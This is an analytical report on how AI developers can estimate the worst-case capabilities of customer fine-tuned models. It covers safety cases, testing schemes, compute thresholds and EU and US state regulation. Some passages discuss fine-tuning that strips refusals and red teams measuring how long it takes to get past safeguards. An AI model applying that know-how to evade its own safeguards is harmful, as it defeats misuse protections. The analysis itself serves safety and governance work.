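Some skills may also appear suddenly. In Kong and colleagues' penetration-testing experiment, for example, the trained model finished far more tasks even though the share of steps it completed hardly rose. A developer should therefore fit separate curves to partial progress and to finished tasks, and use the more worrying result.

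The developer can check a curve by using it to predict the result of the most expensive fine-tuning run before starting that run. If the curve predicts a gain of 6 points at $50,000 and the actual gain is 11, the developer has no good reason to trust the curve at $5 million.

### A stronger model as a ceiling

Sometimes a developer already has good evidence that a stronger model, S, is below the threshold. It can then argue that

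c(M + T) ≤ c(S) < H

OpenAI reasoned partly this way when it compared its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b with o3. One advantage is that the developer doesn't have to turn H into a test score, since its evidence that S is safe might come from expert review, laboratory studies or months of use.

But a fine-tuned model can be weaker than S on average and still surpass it in the one skill that matters. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, scored below GPT-5.5 Pro on several biology tests but above it on correcting unpublished protocols. The developer therefore has to compare the two models skill by skill and give most weight to the skills whose absence usually stops an attacker.

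The argument also fails if S has crossed the threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 High in biology, so a weaker model that scores below GPT-5.5 could still be High, although its lower score could be evidence that it is below Critical. A developer also has no stronger model of its own to compare with its most capable one.

### Limits on data and computing

A developer might instead argue that customers can't get enough data or computing power to teach a model something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments support this argument for a model that lacks a whole field of knowledge. A small laboratory's notebooks probably can't supply that much knowledge.

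A safety case that relies on limits to the customer's data assumes that the model doesn't already have the dangerous ability, and that premise is weak. If the model does have the ability, one example can be enough to bring it out, so a small dataset gives the developer little assurance. Limits on data therefore support an inability argument only after strong elicitation has failed to find the ability.

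Limits on computing have the same weakness, and they also change with time. If the price of computing halves every two years, $50,000 in four years will buy as much as $200,000 does now. On the invented curve above, that adds 1.2 points to u(b). A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service can reconsider its estimate as prices fall, but one that has published its weights has to allow for the lower prices in advance.

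Lawmakers have also considered limits on computing. Wei and colleagues cite SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing. They also note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. Fine-tuning by paying customers is surely foreseeable. But a limit on computing only determines which modified models a developer is responsible for, not how dangerous they could be.

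### Comparison with models already available

A developer can also argue that a fine-tuned version of its model would add little to what people can already do with existing open-weight models. A calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of this argument. It estimates the yearly harm with a new model available, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without it.

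Suppose ten people a year seriously attempt an attack, and each has a 2% chance of success with existing models and a 2.1% chance with the new model. The new model adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about one a century. The total is 0.21 a year, or about one every five years, so the total risk may be unacceptable even if the added risk is acceptable.

Likewise, if the best existing open model scores 62 after fine-tuning and the new one scores 63, the new model adds only one point but is still above the threshold of 60. The comparison can only support a claim about added risk. That may be the right basis for a release decision, since withholding the model would prevent few attacks. The safety case then has to say that it aims to limit added risk, and can't present the result as an inability argument.

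The developer also has to fine-tune the rival models as carefully as its own, or it will misjudge the difference between them. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

The choice of baseline can change the threshold. OpenAI's definition of High in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so new open-weight models don't make the threshold harder to reach. Studies like that of Gupta and colleagues compare a model with public tools, so researchers have to decide whether those tools include open-weight models. If they do, each new open-weight release makes the threshold harder to reach.

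A developer can use more than one of the five methods. Simulated attacks give the best estimates at budgets the developer can afford, and a fitted curve can extend those estimates to larger budgets. A stronger model and limits on data are useful checks. When the methods disagree, the developer should use the highest estimate unless it can explain why that estimate is wrong.

### Fine-tuning in published safety cases

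Published work on safety cases treats fine-tuning both as a way to test a model and as a change someone can make to it later. *Safety case template for frontier AI* mostly covers testing. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, each specifying a kind of attacker, a method and a target. Testers choose tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, to represent each attack, and check whether the model could raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Fine-tuning is part of the most thorough level of testing, which the template reserves for cases involving more sophisticated attackers.

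A novice may misuse a model that experts fine-tuned, so the developer should base its level of testing on the skill of the most capable person who might fine-tune the model.

The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Two of these are that people who discover better ways to use a model may keep them secret, and that a state may have better training data than the testers. For both, the template recommends setting conservative thresholds. In the inequality, this means a larger m or a lower H, but the template doesn't specify by how much.

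*Safety Cases* treats fine-tuning both as a way to test a model and as a risk after release. In its standard inability argument, the model must be unable to do the test tasks "even after being fine-tuned to do so", and must remain incapable as people modify it during a stated period. It gives the example of a model that can't help to make a biological weapon but learns the missing steps from training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. To guard against this, the developer can keep testing the model after release, if nobody else has the weights, or forecast its abilities and leave a comfortable margin.

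*Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that a developer list in advance which later changes the safety case covers, including fine-tuning, and which require a new case. Its sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, and for extra training that uses "over 10% of pre-training compute". For the model in the sketch, 10% is 10²⁵ operations. The security firm's training job used about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300,000 of that amount.

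The sketch is only an illustration, but a developer who copied its 10% figure as the only trigger for a new safety case would miss the changes that matter most here. Almost no customer's training would reach 10%, yet a much smaller job can bring out a hidden ability or make a model far more reliable. A better trigger would include the subject of the training data, a new method such as reinforcement fine-tuning, and any test score above the predicted range.

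Such a list works only if the developer keeps the safety case up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they take it out of service. For a fine-tuning service, that means revising the estimate of u(b) whenever the developer offers a new base model or training method.

OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases is, as its title indicates, about training frontier models. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases as one of several new processes, and that at each stage it asked whether its protections were sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Customer fine-tuning would fit into such a review because it can change a model's capabilities and depends on access to the model.

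### What developers' own rules ask for

Most large developers now have a policy that ties stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a 2023 METR proposal and counts twelve such policies. According to Zhang, nearly all of them set thresholds for cyber operations and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

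Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They found that all five set thresholds but differ substantially in how they define and test them. For weapons, most of the policies are concerned with non-experts, reliable help in making and using a weapon, and expert-level instructions that give the user a material advantage.

A test score alone can't show whether a fine-tuned model crosses such a threshold. The developer may also need a trial in which novices use a version that experts have fine-tuned.

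OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers fine-tuning both as a test before an open-weight release and as a change that can call for a new review, the two roles fine-tuning has in the published safety cases. But it doesn't set a budget for the attacker or a margin for untried methods, so two teams could follow it and reach different conclusions about the same model.

Newer legal requirements haven't replaced the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit those laws and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. OpenAI could state in the revised version that Constantin reported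 on how large an allowance for fine-tuning a capabilities report should include.

Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite left out this allowance, in effect setting u(b) to zero for a customised version. The report doesn't show whether the model was far enough below the threshold for the omission not to matter.

Outsiders often can't check the other terms either. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, whose creators found that no model report met all its criteria. If a developer published its values for c(M), u(b), e, m and H, others could at least see which ones its conclusion depended on.

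### Models already past a threshold

If a model has already crossed a threshold without fine-tuning, its developer can't use an inability argument for that threshold. The developer needs explicit safeguards instead, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes. This applies to OpenAI's Astra in cyber operations.

For a model that is High but not Critical, the developer can apply the same inequality to the Critical threshold. Suppose the model scores 66 and the Critical threshold corresponds to a score of 85. With the same allowances as before, the total is 66 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 81, so fine-tuning shouldn't take the model past the threshold. The developer needs this argument to rule out Critical and a separate argument about safeguards to justify releasing a High model.

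That result is less certain than it looks, because the 6-point uplift was measured on an easier test. The Critical level for cyber operations involves long attacks on well-defended systems without human help, and a test designed to detect the High level may contain few tasks of that kind. Fine-tuning may improve performance more on these tasks than on short ones. The developer should therefore measure the uplift again on tasks that represent the Critical level.

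Clymer and colleagues give a detailed example of an argument from safeguards. Their hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer uses refusals, identity checks, automated filters and account bans, and pays people who report ways around these safeguards. A red team measures how much time it takes to get harmful requests answered despite them.

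Clymer and colleagues then estimate the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success for an attacker who spends time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce p(t) because attackers have to spend part of their time getting around them. Fine-tuning could undo this reduction by removing refusals, and could also raise p(t) by improving the model's help.

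The researchers also simulate a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the unacceptable level, and the developer has promised to correct any problem within one month. But they assume the model without safeguards is only as capable as the original helpful-only version. If a fine-tuned version made the risk rise twice as fast, the developer would still have enough time, about six weeks. If the risk rose more than three times as fast, it would reach the unacceptable level before the developer's one-month deadline.

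Their argument also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. A malicious fine-tuning customer might be both, so a developer who offers fine-tuning has to replace this assumption with evidence that its limits on access work.

### Can a few trials say anything about every customer?

No finite number of training runs can prove a claim about every customer, and neither can testing a random sample of customers' models. If a developer tested 300 models this way and none reached the threshold, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its customers' models did. On a platform with 100,000 models, up to about 1,000 could still be dangerous.

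The developer can get a better estimate by running the trials most likely to produce dangerous capabilities. It can use the most relevant data it can find, the best training methods and the largest budget it allows customers, and then explain why other customers' fine-tuning should produce less dangerous models. For instance, if the developer has already tested a model trained on expert virology, an accountant's model trained on tax returns needs no biology trial of its own. A harmless dataset could still happen to bring out a hidden ability, so the trials should include some unrelated data too.

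The conclusion will still be uncertain, and a safety case should include an estimate of how uncertain it is. *Safety case template for frontier AI* acknowledges that it treats each claim as either true or false, and suggests that later work assign probabilities. If an argument depends on four independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

Such figures are far from the standards of older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives the example of a limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No affordable set of fine-tuning trials could directly support that figure. The template uses a qualitative threshold instead, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from frontier AI against a numerical one. This is more honest than giving a precise number with little evidence for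 it, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement.

Outside experts can check that judgement. *Safety Cases* recommends that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the developer's argument. For fine-tuning, an independent team could receive the budget b and try to beat the developer's predicted score. If the team's score exceeded c(M) + u(b) by more than the allowance for error and untried methods, the developer would have to withdraw the safety case and restrict training. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs the independent trial before release, because it can't restrict training afterwards.

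### When customers have better data

A developer may know how to train a model but lack the most useful training data. The developer's testers can buy public exercises and hire experts, but they don't have the data from the security firm's 2,000 engagements. If they train on weaker examples, they may underestimate u(b) even with a much larger budget than the firm's.

On a fine-tuning API, the developer can avoid much of this problem because the trained model stays on its own machines. The developer can briefly test any model whose training data are close to a dangerous subject, then thoroughly test the models that score highest. This lets it measure the effect of the customer's data instead of guessing. The drawback is that the result comes only after training, so the developer has to test the model before the customer can use it.

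To estimate the worst case for an open-weight model, the developer would need customers' help. A security firm, for example, could train the model on its own computers, run the developer's tests and report only the scores, without sharing its clients' records. A few such partners in security and biotechnology would make the estimate much more realistic than public data could. Firms might agree if the developer offered early access or technical help in return.

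The developer can also measure how much the quality of the training data matters. It could train three copies of the model on the same number of examples, using examples from students for one, working professionals for another and leading experts for the third. If those copies gained 2, 4 and 6 points, a customer with still better examples might gain more than 6. The developer could add another 2 points to m to allow for this, although three results are a weak basis for extrapolation.

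None of this covers an intelligence agency with a secret collection of software flaws, which won't share its data or report a score. A developer can only allow for such an agency with a larger margin or explicitly exclude it from the safety case. Excluding it may be reasonable if the agency could build a comparable tool without the developer's model, but the developer has to argue this separately because trials with weaker data can't establish it.

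## Which limits on access can support the argument, and what do the rules require?

When the estimated worst case is above the threshold, as it was for the invented successor model (65 against 60), the developer can still offer fine-tuning if it limits who can train what. Some limits can make the inability argument hold again, while others only make misuse rarer or easier to stop and so support an argument from safeguards instead.

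Withholding the newest models from fine-tuning lowers c(M). In the invented example, the developer would let customers train the current model, whose total was 56, and offer the successor only for ordinary use. The inability argument then covers every customer, honest or not. But a rule that customers may always train last year's model will eventually give them one that is too capable, so the rule should depend on the model's score rather than its age.

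A cap on data and computing lowers u(b), the most that training could add. Without any uplift, the successor's total is 50 + 5 + 4 = 59, which leaves room for less than 1 point of uplift. On the invented curve, that allows a budget of about $158, enough to train gpt-oss-120b on all of the security firm's records twice at Tinker's prices.

The developer can cap what it sells but not the expert records a customer already owns. A cap also has to count all of a customer's jobs together, because customers can train a model in several rounds. A cap gives little protection against a hidden ability that one example can bring out.

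Verifying customers reduces the number of malicious people who can fine-tune a model but doesn't change what a fine-tuned model can do, so it supports a claim about safeguards, not capabilities. Suppose 100 malicious people a year would use an open service, and identity checks keep out 90. If the other ten are no more dangerous than average, the expected harm falls by 90%. But those who get through may be employees of specialist firms, with access to much better data. If they are five times as likely to succeed as the average, the harm falls by only half. There seems to be no published measurement of how well such checks work for fine-tuning.

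### When there is nothing harmful to filter

Any filter on training data will miss some harmful examples and block some harmless ones. A more basic problem is that the data that improve a model's skills may contain nothing harmful. The security firm's reports describe lawful work that its clients paid for, and a laboratory's notebooks describe how its staff rescued failed experiments. A filter for criminal requests or forbidden instructions would correctly pass both, yet they may be the best available material for teaching a model to break into networks or correct a laboratory protocol.

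Filtering the data by subject instead of harm would block the firm's whole business. The subject is more useful as a reason to test the finished model thoroughly.

### Testing each tuned model before use

Testing replaces the predicted uplift with a measurement. For each tuned model, the developer needs to show that

measured score + e + m < H

The threshold is 60, and the earlier allowances are 5 points for error and 4 for untried methods, so any model that scores 51 or more needs review. The developer can now let customers train the successor, as long as it tests every version before the customer can use it.

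The trigger of 51 is only one point above the successor's starting score of 50. A 400-question test has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a model that gained nothing from training would still trigger a review about a third of the time. With 1,600 questions, the error allowance falls to 2.5 points, the trigger rises to 53.5, and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3%. With either test, a model with a true score of 56, which better elicitation could raise to 60, would go unreviewed about 2% of the time.

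The longer test is also cheaper overall. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens, the short test's 400 questions cost $20 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro and the longer test's 1,600 cost $80. But a third of harmless models need a fuller test after the short one, and those extra tests make the short test more expensive overall.

Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite suggest what that fuller test might contain. Krishna and colleagues used nearly 2,600 questions from four sets on biology and chemistry, along with a virology test, and the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. Running Kimi-K3.1-Pro on those 2,600 questions and 12 attempts at each challenge would cost about $430, including the computers for the challenges. The average cost for a harmless model is therefore about $170 if the developer starts with the short test and $80 if it starts with the long one.

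The table shows one possible scheme. Krishna and colleagues published no costs, so the $100 an hour for specialists and $200 for each participant are assumptions.

| Stage | Which models | Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Every tuned model | 1,600 short questions in each domain | $80 per domain |
| Full automated test | Those that score 53.5 or more | 2,600 questions, and 12 attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges | $430 |
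| Expert review | Those that the full test doesn't clear | Two specialists for a week | $8,000 |
| Human trial | One for each new base model or training method | 800 participants | $160,000 |

The screening questions should be harmless stand-ins that an ordinary model will answer, so that refusals don't hide a gain in skill. They should also stay private, or a customer's data might contain the answers. For the full test, the developer should repeat the customer's training on a helpful-only copy of the model. That doubles the training bill, which would add $3,200 for the security firm with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The full test should also include some long tasks, because short ones can miss an improvement in recovering from errors.

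The third stage could follow the method used by Amazon's expert testers. They used private hacking exercises with no solutions in circulation. The model first worked alone, then received extra context where it had failed, and finally worked with a person.

Screening costs little compared with training. The $80 test adds 2.5% to the cost of the firm's $3,200 training job. For gpt-oss-120b, the same test costs about $3 and training costs $74. But screening 100,000 tuned models at Kimi-K3.1-Pro's prices would cost a platform $8 million per domain.

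A model can also pass even though the developer underestimated how much fine-tuning would raise its score. If a customer's training raised the current model from 41 to 50, the score would be below the trigger, but the 9-point gain would be 3 points more than the largest gain the developer had predicted. The customer could use the model, but the developer should revise its estimate of u(b) before it offers larger jobs.

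This kind of testing works best with honest customers, who have no reason to disguise what their model can do. The developer must also keep the weights, because a customer who downloads them can continue training, and the test result then no longer applies.

### Monitoring use afterwards

Monitoring supports the claim that the developer would notice misuse and stop it in time. Zhang points out that the developer of a closed model can respond by updating its filters as well as cutting off access.

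For the security firm's model, the developer would have to distinguish a lawful attack from a criminal one. It could ask the firm to register the networks that its clients have authorised it to attack, and then flag any work on other networks. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because it is hard to tell from a question about a failed protocol why someone is asking. An intrusion may also be over in hours, so an alert that staff read the next day can only help to prevent later ones.

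### What closing an API achieves

A customer who can't use a fine-tuning API can train an open-weight model privately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in cyber seems to be longer. AISI's 2026 estimate was four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. *How far behind are open models* argues that the general gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest. If that applied to Epoch's index, a measured gap of four months would be closer to eight. The same analysis warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies that host open models for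 testers sometimes run them badly.

The effect of closing a fine-tuning service therefore depends on how old its models are. OpenAI is closing a service whose main models date from spring 2025. Epoch estimates that the best open models of November 2026 are about level with closed models from July 2026. Ending access to GPT-4.1 thus does very little to limit a malicious customer, who can train a better model elsewhere.

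Refusing to let customers train the newest models can give defenders time to find and repair flaws with a better model before attackers have an equivalent. If the time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the closed model can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the lagging models can. The argument is weaker in biology, where a few months is short compared with the time needed to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

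Private training also has practical obstacles. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi-K3.1-Pro would fill the memory of about 70 H100s, which would cost $210 an hour to rent at the price assumed earlier. That would discourage a novice, but $50,000 would pay for nearly 240 hours. Services such as Tinker remove the difficulty for anyone they accept.

The case against restriction is that it mainly burdens honest customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. Without the API, the security firm could probably manage with one of them. But it would then own a model that was slightly weaker and much harder to control, because no developer would test or monitor it and a thief could copy it.

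For older models, testing each tuned version therefore seems better than closing the service. For a frontier model, a delay of several months may justify the burden on honest customers, particularly in cyber. But the delay can't support a permanent claim, and it could be much shorter for a particular skill if someone published a heavily retrained open model, as in METR's start-up example.

### Who is responsible after a modification

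The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

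A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one instead. The fixed figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Training TxGemma, one of the larger specialist projects described earlier, took about 1.1 × 10²² operations, a third of the lower figure.

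The table compares four training jobs with the one-third mark, using chip-hours or tokens as a measure of computing.

| Training job | Amount used | One-third mark | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security firm's records, gpt-oss-120b | 2 H100-hours | 700,000 H100-hours | 1/350,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' retraining on biology papers | 305 million tokens | 183 billion tokens | 1/600 |
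| $1 million of computing, gpt-oss-120b | 330,000 H100-hours | 700,000 H100-hours | About half |
| $5 million of computing, gpt-oss-120b | 1.7 million H100-hours | 700,000 H100-hours | 2.4 times |

Even an attacker who spent $1 million on computing, the bottom of the range in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, would fall below the threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few current modifications reach it and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

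The test is weak because computing is a poor measure of new skill. O'Brien and colleagues raised their filtered models' biology scores with a six-hundredth of the computing that the test requires. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, makes a similar objection because its lawyers have seen institutions quickly change an open-weight model's capabilities with a fairly small dataset. Since the test is only indicative, a regulator could perhaps argue that a small fine-tuning job had caused a significant change. But in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission ties provider status to the one-third figure and expects most fine-tuning to create no provider duties. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them.

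Below the mark, the original developer remains largely responsible for the model. The Commission shifts responsibility for modifications above the mark because the developer "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such a large modification. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is the purpose of estimating u(b).

Fine-tuning through an API may leave the developer with even more responsibility. According to a footnote, control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If the developer counts as the modifier, the tuned version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle.

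A modifier who crosses the threshold with such a model becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The modifier has to document only the modification, but must also assess and reduce systemic risk.

### What three American states require

American state law has moved away from an explicit allowance for fine-tuning. At one stage, California's vetoed SB 1047 offered an exemption to developers who could rule out hazardous capabilities. According to the California Legislature, they would have had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". This requirement is close to the inequality used here, which includes terms for uplift and untried methods. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would also have directly covered some fine-tuned versions if their fine-tuning used more than a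 set amount of computing.

California's later law, SB 53, has no such margin. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. A customer becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing itself, which is over 30 million times what the security firm used for its job with gpt-oss-120b.

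SB 53 affects developers who offer fine-tuning because it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, which covers both a fine-tuning API and published weights. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a model. It must do so again for a "substantially modified version", but the developer's own safety framework describes how it decides what counts as one. The law doesn't specify whether a customer's tuned model could qualify, or require the developer to estimate how dangerous such a model could be.

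SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because an open-weight model would give the same answer.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed its amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a developer's own post-training could push a model over the 10²⁶ limit. The law mostly doesn't cover customers, because companies that only use or build on other developers' models, including through an API, aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements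 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. A developer could use this to blame a customer who had fine-tuned its model. The customer might reply that the developer knew customers would train the model but never tested what they could turn it into. The Act doesn't settle who would be right.

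Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, repeats California's wording on fine-tuning and modification and requires annual audits from 2028. The auditors would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law and with its own safety framework. If the developer had promised in that framework to estimate the worst fine-tuned model, the auditors could check that it had done so, but the text doesn't require that promise.
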